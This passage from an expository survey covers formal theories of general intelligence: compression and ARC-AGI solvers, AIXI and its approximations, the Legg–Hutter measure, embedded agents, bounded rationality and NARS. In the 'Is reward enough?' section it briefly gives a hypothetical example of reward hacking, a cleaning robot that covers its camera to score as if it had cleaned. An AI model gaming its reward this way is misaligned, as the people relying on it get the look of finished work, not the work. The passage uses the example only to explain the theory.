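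The choice of machine also matters more when the predictor is an approximation. If K differs by at most c bits between two machines, Li and Teng's bound for a network trained on one and tested on the other multiplies η by about 4^c. A 10-bit difference gives a factor of about a million. This is a worst-case bound, but the constant c, which is harmless for the ideal predictor in the long run, may matter for a trained one.

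### Two trials on ARC-AGI puzzles

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which measure how well a system picks up new skills from a few examples, are a fairly direct test of compression. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) used two-part minimum description length (MDL) on such puzzles, counting the bits needed to describe the objects and to correct the cells that the description got wrong.

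For each puzzle, Liao and Gu's CompressARC trains a neural network from random weights, using only that puzzle. The network turns a block of random noise into colours for all the grids, including the missing answer. The loss is the number of bits needed to specify the noise plus the number needed to correct the known grids. The missing grid adds nothing to the loss, so its colours follow from whatever compact description the network finds for the rest.

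In one puzzle, the solver has to colour each box according to its side of the grid. After 50 training steps the network was copying the lines between the boxes, and by step 350 it had matched the colours to the directions. By the end, the information in its input amounted to the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would state the rule.

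CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 34.75% of the training puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card and scored 4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. A standard image network trained on single puzzles scored 0.75% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. OpenAI's o3, which was trained on internet-scale data, scored 87.5% on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2024.

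Liao and Gu have shown that a network can learn a rule from a single puzzle, but it is less clear that compression is the reason. They built the network by hand so that rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours makes no difference, and they used the training puzzles to refine the design. Their loss also leaves out the length of the network's 76,000 weights, which are fitted to each puzzle. Even at one bit each, the weights would take up more space than a plain list of eight full-size grids. CompressARC therefore finds a short input for a network whose weights aren't counted, rather than a short program for the puzzle in the literal sense.

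An experiment by the independent researcher mvakde suggests the same. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, mvakde trained a small transformer from scratch on many puzzles at once, for a total computing cost of 67 cents. It scored 44%, but only 20%, the same as CompressARC, when trained on each puzzle separately. Removing the part of the design that represents positions in three dimensions lowered the score from 44% to 24%. Shared experience between puzzles and a suitable representation each accounted for a large part of the result. In an earlier post, *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, mvakde had guessed that the method worked because of compression, but admitted not knowing.

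*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program that uses no neural networks. It looks for explicit rules that compress a puzzle well, and a person can read every rule it finds. An evolutionary search improves a population of candidate rules, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers for ideas such as movement and counting. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, at 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. The winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private set at $0.20 per puzzle, over 5,000 times the cost. A combination of the two programs reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard.

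By December 2026 these scores were far below the frontier. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the year's winner reached 91.25% on the private set. AlexNot is more interesting for its price than for its score. Case and Danger also adapted it to recover differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements, so the approach isn't limited to coloured grids. But AlexNot uses compression only to determine which of two rules is better. The search and the pattern-matchers produce the rules, which is why Case and Danger list three principles in their title.

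### What compression leaves out

The best evidence that compression and intelligence go together comes from comparing language models. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reports that models' average benchmark scores rise almost linearly as they compress text better. However, larger models with more training data improve on both measures, so the correlation does not show that intelligence is only compression. Not everyone agrees that the shortest explanation is best, either; a rival proposal is to choose the hypothesis that rules out the least, a property called weakness.

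A larger difficulty is that compression provides a way to rank explanations but not a way to find them. There are about 10^30 binary programs of 100 digits, and knowing that the shortest one that fits the data would be the best does little to help find it. CompressARC avoids the problem by using gradient descent on a network, and AlexNot by using evolution with hints. Most of the engineering in both systems went into making good explanations easy to reach. Even if search is only a means of compressing, two machines with the same principle can differ enormously in ability, and the principle does not explain why.

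Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how much computation is needed, which Finzi and colleagues consider a serious flaw. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned superhuman play from only a game's rules and a learning algorithm, both of which are short. Judged by K, its large network contains almost no information beyond these, even though it learned a great deal. By contrast, a file of randomly generated passwords has a high K but contains nothing worth learning. Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, "epiplexity", which counts only the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. It is a version of MDL with a limit on computation, so it keeps most of the idea of compression while fixing this flaw.

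The objection about action is harder to answer. A compressor trained on barometer readings and weather records will learn that a falling needle predicts rain, because this saves bits. If the data include no case of someone pushing the needle down by hand, learning that this doesn't cause rain saves no bits. An agent has to know what its own actions will cause, and often the only way to find out is to try them.

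Prediction can produce useful behaviour if the data contain examples of it. A language model that predicts what a good programmer would type next is, in effect, programming, but its goals come from the people who wrote the text. Compression by itself contains no goals. A robot with a perfect model of its maze could predict the location of the charger, but nothing in that model would make it go there when its battery ran low.

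## Maximising reward across all computable environments

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor into an agent that maximises reward. The agent, AIXI, treats its environment as an unknown program, predicts what each course of action would bring, and takes the first step of the one with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but it describes exactly what an agent might do with unlimited computation, and most later theorists of general agents have started from it.

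### How AIXI chooses an action

The programs in Solomonoff's sum only print a sequence. Those in AIXI's sum also read the agent's actions, so each one specifies how the environment would respond to anything the agent might do. Suppose an agent has a red button and a green one, has pressed red once, and has received 1 point. The table shows three programs that might describe its environment.

| Program | Length | Weight | Fits the past? | Share |
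|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red pays 0, green pays 1 | 5 | 1/32 | No | 0% |
| Red pays 1, green pays 0 | 5 | 1/32 | Yes | 80% |
| Red pays 1, green pays 4 | 7 | 1/128 | Yes | 20% |

With one press remaining, red is worth 1 point and green is worth an expected 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the agent presses red. With two presses remaining, it can use the first result to choose the second press. If it presses green and receives 4, it presses green again, for a total of 8. If it receives 0, it switches to red, for a total of 1. The expected total from pressing green first is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4, compared with 2 for pressing red twice, so it presses green. The agent explores without being told to when it has enough presses left to benefit from what it might learn.

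Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write the rule for the action at step t as

aₜ* = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the parentheses after each max and Σ show what it ranges over. Here aₜ, oₜ and rₜ are the action, observation and reward at step t, and m is the number of further steps the agent looks ahead. The program q has ℓ(q) binary digits and runs on a universal Turing machine U. The last sum covers every q that, given the actions a₁ to aₜ₊ₘ, outputs exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ. Because that string begins with what has already happened, programs that contradict the past contribute nothing.

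The square brackets contain the total reward of one imagined future. Each Σ over observations and rewards takes a weighted sum over what the environment might do, and each max reflects the assumption that the agent will then choose its best action. "Arg max" gives the action that achieves the maximum.

Solomonoff's guarantee carries over to AIXI's predictions. If a computable process μ produces the observations and rewards, the total expected squared error is again at most about 0.69 K(μ), whatever the agent does. But the bound covers only the consequences of actions the agent takes. Unlike a text predictor, which sees the right answer at every step, an agent never sees what reward a different action would have produced.

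### The Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Hutter used the same parts to define intelligence itself. After surveying some 70 informal definitions, they concluded in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". Their formula for the intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, and V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ. Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many, so they halve an environment's weight for each extra binary digit in its shortest program.

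This example compares two policies in three environments with buttons A and B. In the first two environments, the kth press can earn 1/2^k points. The "steady" policy always presses A. The "versatile" policy alternates buttons, starting with A, but enters the right code if it sees a lock. The program lengths are invented.

| Environment | K(μ) | Weight | V, steady | V, versatile | Adds to Υ, steady | Adds to Υ, versatile |
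|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for each A | 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.1250 | 0.0833 |
| Pays for each change of button | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.0156 |
| Shows a lock, pays 1 for the code | 12 | 1/4,096 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| Total | | | | | 0.1250 | 0.0992 |

The steady policy scores higher, although it earns no reward in two of the three environments. This is partly because the sample happens to omit an environment that rewards each B, which is just as simple as the first one. Adding it raises the versatile policy's score by 0.0417 and leaves the steady policy's unchanged, so the versatile policy leads by 0.141 to 0.125. But about 98% of that lead comes from the environment that rewards changes, and opening the lock still makes almost no difference.

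Skill at a few complicated tasks therefore adds little to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations, because Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess. In their ranking, agents that remember more of the past or look further ahead place above the table-keeping program, and AIXI comes first because its definition and the measure share a formula.

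A complex environment can be easy. Its scenery might take a long program to describe, yet an agent could receive full reward for doing nothing. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity, not difficulty, because they want to favour agents that prefer simple explanations. They point out that IQ tests do the same with questions about the next number in a sequence.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is reasonable, because an IQ test that rewards the same preference for simplicity is not independent evidence that the preference suits the world. Goldblum and colleagues' finding that the labels of real datasets compress well is better evidence, though it concerns prediction rather than action.

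### Approximations of AIXI

Hutter's own computable version of AIXI is AIXItl, which he describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. It considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. To avoid following a bad program with an inflated estimate, it first searches all proofs up to a set length and keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate the reward they would earn.

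Hutter proved that AIXItl's provable expected reward is at least as high as that of any program within these limits that has one. Its running time per action is of the order of 2^l × t. For programs of 1,000 binary digits, or 125 bytes, 2^l is about 10^301, and the initial search for proofs takes even longer. The theorem also doesn't cover programs that act well but have no provable expected reward, which would probably include any large neural network.

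Veness and colleagues instead replaced each half of AIXI with something a workstation could run. For prediction, their program, MC-AIXI-CTW, uses prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from some of the most recent ones. An algorithm called context tree weighting averages over all such trees up to a chosen depth without listing them, and gives more weight to smaller trees.

The program plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a sample of possible futures and concentrates on the actions that have looked best so far. Checking every future would be impractical even in a small maze, because with 4 actions and 16 possible observations there are 64^8, or about 280 trillion, sequences of eight steps.

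The researchers tested the program on eight small games and a version of Pac-Man. It received no rules, only binary digits. In the game Tiger, for example, one door hides gold, which earns 10 points, and the other hides a tiger, which loses 100. Listening deducts 1 point and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the other door earns an average of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points. After two reports that agree, the chance of being right is 97% and the average rises to about 6.7 points. The program had to discover this from experience. The table shows what it needed for near-optimal play in five of the games.

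| Game | Steps of experience | Planning time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Rock-paper-scissors, against a predictable opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 seconds |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses, against a random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Kuhn poker, with a three-card deck | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

In Pac-Man, which had about 10^60 possible states, the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

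A single program learned all these games from digits alone, as one would hope of a domain-independent principle, but Veness and colleagues still chose the depth of the trees, the distance of the look-ahead and the amount of random exploration separately for each game. Random exploration was needed because the program looked no more than 12 steps ahead, often too few to reveal the benefit of an experiment. They also thought it unrealistic to expect the program to handle real images or sound, which short suffix trees predict badly.

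### Using the measure as a test

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned Υ into a practical test called Algorithmic IQ. They generated random programs in BF, a language with eight instructions, and used each one as an environment. Longer programs are less likely to come up by chance, so the sampling applies the weights without anyone having to calculate K. Legg and Veness discarded programs that ran too long or ignored the agent, and ran the rest twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent that acts at random scores zero.

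The agents ranked as expected. From worst to best, they were the random agent, one that tracks the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning, and MC-AIXI-CTW. Q-learning estimates the future reward for each action in each situation and corrects the estimate after every step. MC-AIXI-CTW needed long runs to perform well because its more complex model takes longer to learn.

The order stayed the same after small changes to the language, such as a different number of symbols. That is encouraging, but Legg and Veness tried only one basic design. Their environments were also rather strange. Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer. The researchers found programs of under five symbols uninteresting and many programs of 30 symbols incomprehensible.

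In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) wanted a test that would work for people, animals and machines, fast or slow. An examiner can stop their "anytime" test at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. The test begins with simple environments and adjusts their complexity and pace to the agent's performance.

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) then built a version with an interface for people and compared human performance with that of Q-learning. Legg and Veness describe the environments as sets of three, six or nine randomly connected locations, in which the reward and the punishment moved along a fixed random path. People did no better than Q-learning.

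Few people would conclude that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns of this kind suit algorithms better than people. People arrive with assumptions about objects, places and one another, and a randomly connected set of locations makes most of those assumptions useless. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes a similar case from 2003, when Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs that scored about as well as people on ordinary IQ tests. Researchers took this to show that IQ tests are invalid for machines. By the same reasoning, the 2011 version of the universal test is invalid for comparing machines with people.

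A defender of the measure could reply that people's average performance across all computable environments is unimpressive. That is close to LeCun's view that human intelligence is specialised. It may be true, but then Υ measures something other than the ability that lets people do science and run companies. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues wanted environments closer to real life. Their anYnt project page lists a 2011 proposal for a more realistic weighting of environments, the Darwin–Wallace distribution.

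### What a bad prior does to an agent

Solomonoff's predictor makes only a limited number of extra mistakes if the universal machine is chosen badly. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such guarantee. They constructed a "dogmatic" prior from an arbitrary computable policy, such as always taking the same action. The prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once it deviates. An agent that keeps following the policy gets no evidence against this.

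Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent assigns a 91% probability to the punishing environment. Even if pressing green gave the maximum reward forever in every other environment, its expected value would be at most 0.09, so an agent that expects 0.1 from pressing red will keep pressing red. With a prior of this kind, AIXI can end up predicting only one digit in three correctly, when tossing a coin would get half of them right.

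Requiring a short translator between the agent's machine and a standard one would not reliably exclude such priors. In this example, four binary digits are enough to make the dogmatic machine imitate the standard one, and the translator in the other direction is also short if the policy is simple. The requirement also leaves open which machine should be the standard.

These results undermine most of the claims that AIXI is optimal. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum of Υ on another, and a policy of doing nothing can score close to the maximum. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any two policies that differ, some environment rewards the first for ever from the point where they diverge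 and never rewards the second again. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior under which AIXItl never acts.

Leike and Hutter accept that their priors are unnatural. Legg and Veness had argued that a simple, natural machine should behave sensibly, and their rankings offer some support. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to define one based on how easily machines can simulate one another, but this approach turned out to have no solution.

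Extra exploration is a more promising remedy. BayesExp, a variant of AIXI by Tor Lattimore, explores enough for its average performance to approach the optimum whatever its prior. To do this, it has to try actions that it expects to be disastrous. The standard of success is also lenient. It compares an agent with the best that is still possible from its current position, so an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal if it does as well as it can there.

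Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, proved a stronger result for a different kind of agent. Whereas AIXI predicts observations and rewards and then plans, their agent, AIQI, directly predicts how much reward will follow each action if it continues to behave as it does now. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but occasionally chooses at random. It weights many candidate predictors by their past success, much as Solomonoff's method weights programs. Checking a prediction requires the rewards from many steps, so AIQI rotates through several mixtures of predictors, returning to each one only after the results of its last prediction are known.

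For any tolerance ε, AIQI with suitable settings eventually keeps its expected reward within ε of the best achievable in every environment of its class. Lattimore and Hutter showed that agents that never choose at random, including AIXI, can't meet this standard when ε is below 1/4. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1% and ε is 0.1, Kim and Lee's theorem allows at most one random choice in 10,000. These random choices are rare but never stop, so AIQI will eventually press a fatal button if one is always within reach.

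The result shows that an agent can approach optimal behaviour without an explicit model of its environment, at least given unlimited computation. It does not establish how long this takes. AIQI also learns less than AIXI from watching others. It estimates the value of an action followed by the other agent's choices, which may be bad, and Kim and Lee prove that it can fail to find a good policy where AIXI would succeed.

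### Agents that are part of their environment

AIQI predicts the results of its own future behaviour, so the correct predictor depends on the agent, which in turn depends on its predictors. Kim and Lee have to assume that the correct predictor is among the candidates, a condition called a grain of truth.

AIXI's hypotheses about its environment do not include AIXI itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect to be in the game. AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can change how it chooses actions, which is false for a robot that could drop a weight on its own processor. AIXI also cannot model another AIXI correctly, because its hypotheses cover only computable environments and AIXI is not computable.

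The most direct fix is to let a single program generate both the agent's actions and its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. They proved that its predictor can fail even in an environment that returns each action as the next reward. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never reliably assigns a high probability to this continuing. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence, so the failure may not matter in practice. Rescaling the predictions so that they add up to 1 removes the problem for every deterministic environment. It is not known whether this works in environments that involve chance.

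A more thorough repair uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering at random where a definite answer would make itself false. Agents with access to the oracle can include one another among their hypotheses and so satisfy the grain-of-truth condition. Wyeth and Hutter consider the approach excellent but seriously limited, because it still assumes unlimited computation.

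*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) used reflective oracles to design agents that hold beliefs about whole universes, including themselves. Such an agent predicts its own actions, so its choice becomes evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other copy does. But an agent that thinks there is a 90% chance the other will make the same choice expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. It will cooperate if it puts that chance above 5/7.

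Meulemans and colleagues proved that, given a grain of truth, their agents converge to an approximate equilibrium in which each does the best it can by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. They also proved that an agent with a Solomonoff prior always expects some similarity between itself and its environment, because a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs. Philosophers still dispute whether it is rational to cooperate because of such similarity, since neither copy's choice causes the other's.

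An earlier variant, Self-AIXI, also predicts its own actions, but the original proof that it approaches optimal behaviour relied on an unjustified assumption. Kim and Lee removed the assumption by adding random exploration.

### Is reward enough?

All these agents take their reward as given. That makes them flexible, because anything can trigger a reward, from winning a game to writing a novel. But the reward may not match what people wanted. If a cleaning robot earns points whenever its camera detects no dirt, covering the camera earns as many points as cleaning. AIXI would choose whichever method it expected to earn more reward, and this behaviour would count as intelligent under Υ.

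Legg and Hutter reply that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. This explains why a measure of intelligence needs goals, but not where a machine's reward should come from.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed an informal version of the principle in *Reward Is Enough*, suggesting that maximising reward in a rich environment is sufficient to produce most of the abilities that researchers study separately, such as perception, language and social intelligence. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from finding them, but it doesn't need a separate goal for each. The breadth of abilities in this proposal comes from the demands of one complex environment, rather than from a prior over all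 computable environments as in AIXI.

Vamplew and colleagues (2022) objected in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* that a single number represents several goals poorly. A household robot has to balance speed, cleanliness and safety, and its owner may want to change the balance later. A robot that has learned only the combined score may then have to relearn, whereas separate scores would let it adapt. Silver and colleagues had already noted that a single reward can be a weighted combination of objectives. Such a reward can represent any fixed balance, but somebody has to choose the weights in advance.

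Some kinds of reward also can't express certain goals. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) studies rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms in turn and should use the same door, left or right, in both. For "left, left" to beat "left, right", the left door in the second room must give more reward than the right one, but for "right, right" to beat "right, left", it must give less. No reward of this kind can satisfy both conditions. A reward that depends on the whole history can, and AIXI allows for one, but it is more complicated to specify.

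*Reward Is Enough* is also hard to test. Almost any ability can help an agent obtain some reward, so finding a new ability in a successful agent would not count against the hypothesis. A clear failure would not refute it either, because its defenders could blame the environment or the learning algorithm, and Silver and colleagues do not say how much experience an agent would need. Current practice does not settle the matter. As Meulemans and colleagues describe it, developers first train a large model to predict data and then use reward to improve it. Reward has clearly helped such models with mathematics and programming, but those models had already learned a great deal from human text.

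## Adapting with limited knowledge and resources

Hutter defined AIXI for a machine with unlimited computation and only later worked out versions that could run. Other researchers think a machine needs intelligence because it has too little time, memory and information to work out the right answer. They therefore start from these limits, and argue that a theory that adds them at the end leaves out the reason intelligence is needed.

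### The best program for a given machine

Herbert Simon, later a co-author of the General Problem Solver, came to this idea through economics. Economists assumed a decision-maker who knows every option, foresees every consequence and can calculate which is best. In 1955 Simon proposed replacing this figure with one whose behaviour is possible with the information and computing power that organisms have. He soon named the idea bounded rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. His own models mostly "satisficed", meaning they searched only until they found an option that met a preset standard. For example, a house seller satisfices by deciding to take the first offer above £300,000.

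The encyclopedia also gives an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which someone has to bet on a digit far along in the expansion of π. The digit follows logically from what the person already knows, so the standard theory of rational choice requires them to compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

Satisficing describes how people and firms behave, but it doesn't tell a designer how to build the best agent with limited means. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a standard for this. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine can run would do better in its environment. If L(M) is the set of programs that machine M can run, and V(l, M, E) is the expected score of program l on M in environment E, the best program is

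l* = arg max(l in L(M)) V(l, M, E).

The maximum ranges over programs, not actions. In the bet on π, the best action is always to name the correct digit. But if the machine has one second and computing the digit takes an hour, the best program may be one that guesses and refuses any bet that pays less than nine to one.

Russell and Subramanian contrast this with a program that eventually returns the right choice, however late. A chess program of that kind could take 10^50 times too long to move. Another option is an agent that picks the best computation for each decision, but picking also takes time and is often harder than the original problem. Bounded optimality avoids this regress by having the designer find the best program in advance, which is still difficult. Russell and Subramanian could construct provably optimal programs only for a simple class of machines, which they illustrated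 with a model of a mail-sorting facility. AIXItl falls well short of bounded optimality because it needs far more time per action than the programs it considers, so it could not run on the machine they were meant for.

Limits can also change which behaviour is rational. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, two players with unlimited reasoning ability will always defect, but a largely cooperative equilibrium exists if both are simple machines with few enough internal states.

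### Wang's definition

Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". "Insufficient" is stronger than Simon's "bounded". A pocket calculator's memory is bounded, but it is sufficient for the sums the calculator accepts, and the calculator can reject everything else. Under Wang's definition, a system must be finite, work in real time, and accept tasks with any content, provided they come in a form it can represent. Working in real time means that new tasks can arrive at any moment and late answers lose value.

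With limited knowledge and resources, no answer is certain to be right. Wang therefore says a system adapts if it uses past experience to predict the future and allocate its resources, even if the world then changes and the adjustment makes things worse. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin reply that success should count for slightly more, as it does when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent. They have a point, because otherwise a system could fail at everything and still count as intelligent.

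Legg and Hutter considered adding resource limits to their definition of intelligence but decided that this would be "either superfluous, or wrong", since people do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. Wang answers that every intelligence test has a time limit, and that few people would call it intelligent to evaluate every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does. The dispute is partly about what "intelligence" means, but it also affects what people build. Wang designs small reasoning steps that each take a fixed time and lets the system combine them as each task requires, rather than trying to speed up an ideal agent.

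### Evidence in place of truth

The result is the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). "Non-axiomatic" means that nothing the system learns is beyond revision. It stores beliefs as relations between terms, such as "robin → bird", which means that a robin is a kind of bird. Wang (2012), in *Non-Axiomatic Logic*, attaches two numbers to each belief:

f = w⁺/w and c = w/(w + k),

where w is the amount of evidence and w⁺ is the part in favour. The frequency f is the favourable share. The confidence c compares the evidence so far with a small amount k of future evidence, which Wang sets to 1 in his examples. If three of four pieces of evidence are favourable, f is 0.75 and c is 0.8, and one more piece could move f anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8. With 300 favourable pieces out of 400, f is still 0.75, but c is above 0.99 and one more piece makes almost no difference.

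The deduction rule takes "S → M" and "M → P" and derives "S → P", with

f = f₁f₂ and c = f₁f₂c₁c₂.

The revision rule merges two beliefs about the same statement by adding up their evidence:

w = w₁ + w₂ and w⁺ = w₁⁺ + w₂⁺.

The new f and c follow from these totals. To get from confidence back to evidence, the system uses w = kc/(1 − c).

Suppose NARS learns that penguins are birds and that birds fly, and later hears from a separate source that penguins do not fly.

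| Belief | f | c | w | w⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins are birds | 1.00 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Birds fly | 0.90 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| Penguins fly (deduced) | 0.90 | 0.73 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Penguins fly (from the new source) | 0.00 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Penguins fly (revised) | 0.21 | 0.92 | 11.7 | 2.4 |

The deduction gives f = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 and c = 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73. That confidence is equivalent to 2.7 pieces of evidence, so the direct report, equivalent to 9, outweighs it. The revised belief is that penguins probably do not fly, and its confidence is higher than that of either belief merged to form it.

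NARS can also generalise. From "robins are animals" and "robins are birds", each with f = 1 and c = 0.9, the induction rule derives "birds are animals" with a confidence of 0.45. With k = 1, the confidence from a single induction cannot exceed 0.5. Ten such inductions, each from a different kind of bird, would raise the confidence to 0.89 if their sources were separate.

To avoid counting evidence twice, the system keeps a list of the inputs behind each belief. If two lists overlap, it keeps the belief with the higher confidence instead of merging them. The lists have a maximum length, so the system can lose track of distant sources and occasionally count them again. Wang accepts this as a consequence of finite memory.

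A statistician could store the same two counts and call the result a probability estimate. NARS differs from standard probability theory because its beliefs rest on different bodies of evidence and may contradict one another. Critics of such systems point out that anyone with inconsistent beliefs can be led into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Wang replies that this shows why consistency is desirable, but not that a finite system open to surprises can achieve it.

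### Dividing attention

NARS always has more tasks than it can finish. It keeps them in a store that Wang calls a bag, where each item has a priority between 0 and 1. The chance of picking an item is proportional to its priority. Three tasks with priorities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 have chances of 57%, 29% and 14%. If a fourth arrives with a priority of 0.6, the chances become 40%, 20%, 10% and 30%, and NARS doesn't have to draw up a new schedule.

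In each cycle, NARS picks a concept such as "bird", then a task and a belief stored under that concept, and applies whichever rules fit the pair. It puts the items back with adjusted priorities and stores any new conclusions as tasks. Priorities decay over time. A belief that supplies a better answer gains priority, while the question it answered loses some. When a bag is full, NARS forgets by removing the item with the lowest priority.

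The system never treats a question as finished. It gives the best answer it has and reports a better one if it finds one. The same question can therefore get different answers on different days, depending on what other tasks are competing for the system's attention. People's answers vary in the same way, but this variation makes the system harder to test than an ordinary program.

Wang admits that all this depends on the environment. In a static environment a fixed program is simpler and more efficient, and in a chaotic one nothing works. NARS is meant for environments that change, but not too fast. It also makes assumptions, such as the value of k and the rate at which priorities decay. Wang calls k a "personality parameter" because he sees no way to find its best value.

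### What NARS has done

Wang reports that NARS reproduces several human reasoning biases that nobody programmed into it. Once its beliefs include times, it can also model classical conditioning, the kind of learning that led Pavlov's dogs to salivate at a signal for food.

Most applied work uses OpenNARS or its more practical successor, OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), both of which are open source. *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (2021) describes what its authors believed was the first use of NARS for visual reasoning in real time. In *Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning* (2022), NARS combines the type, position, speed and direction of vehicles with background knowledge to predict risks and issue alerts.

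*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) presents a benchmark that pairs reasoning problems in English with programs for ONA. The benchmark includes only problems for which ONA, running the program, produced the known correct answer. It can therefore test how well another system translates English into ONA's language, but not how often ONA reasons correctly.

These projects show that NARS can run in real time and serve as part of a larger system. But each covers one kind of task, and the logic is still changing. *DriftScript* (2026), which introduces a language for programming NARS agents, lists nine levels of the logic, which begin with simple relations, move on to time and goals, and end with self-monitoring. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) identifies a paradox in how the logic handles goals and proposes an extension to resolve it.

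### A system that writes its own models

Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University works from nearly the same definition. In *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, Thórisson (2020) praises Wang's version as "highly compact" and adds the words "discretionarily constrained". His system, AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture), starts from a small "seed" of code and builds the rest of its knowledge from experience.

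AERA's knowledge consists of many small causal models. One might be that if a hand lets go of a cup, the cup falls. AERA can run this model forwards to predict what will happen to the cup, or backwards from the goal of having the cup on the floor to the subgoal of letting go. It runs many such lines of reasoning in parallel, gives more time to the more valuable ones, and can interrupt a plan when a better option appears. Wang quotes the project's description of AERA as the only system in existence that achieves "bounded recursive self-improvement".

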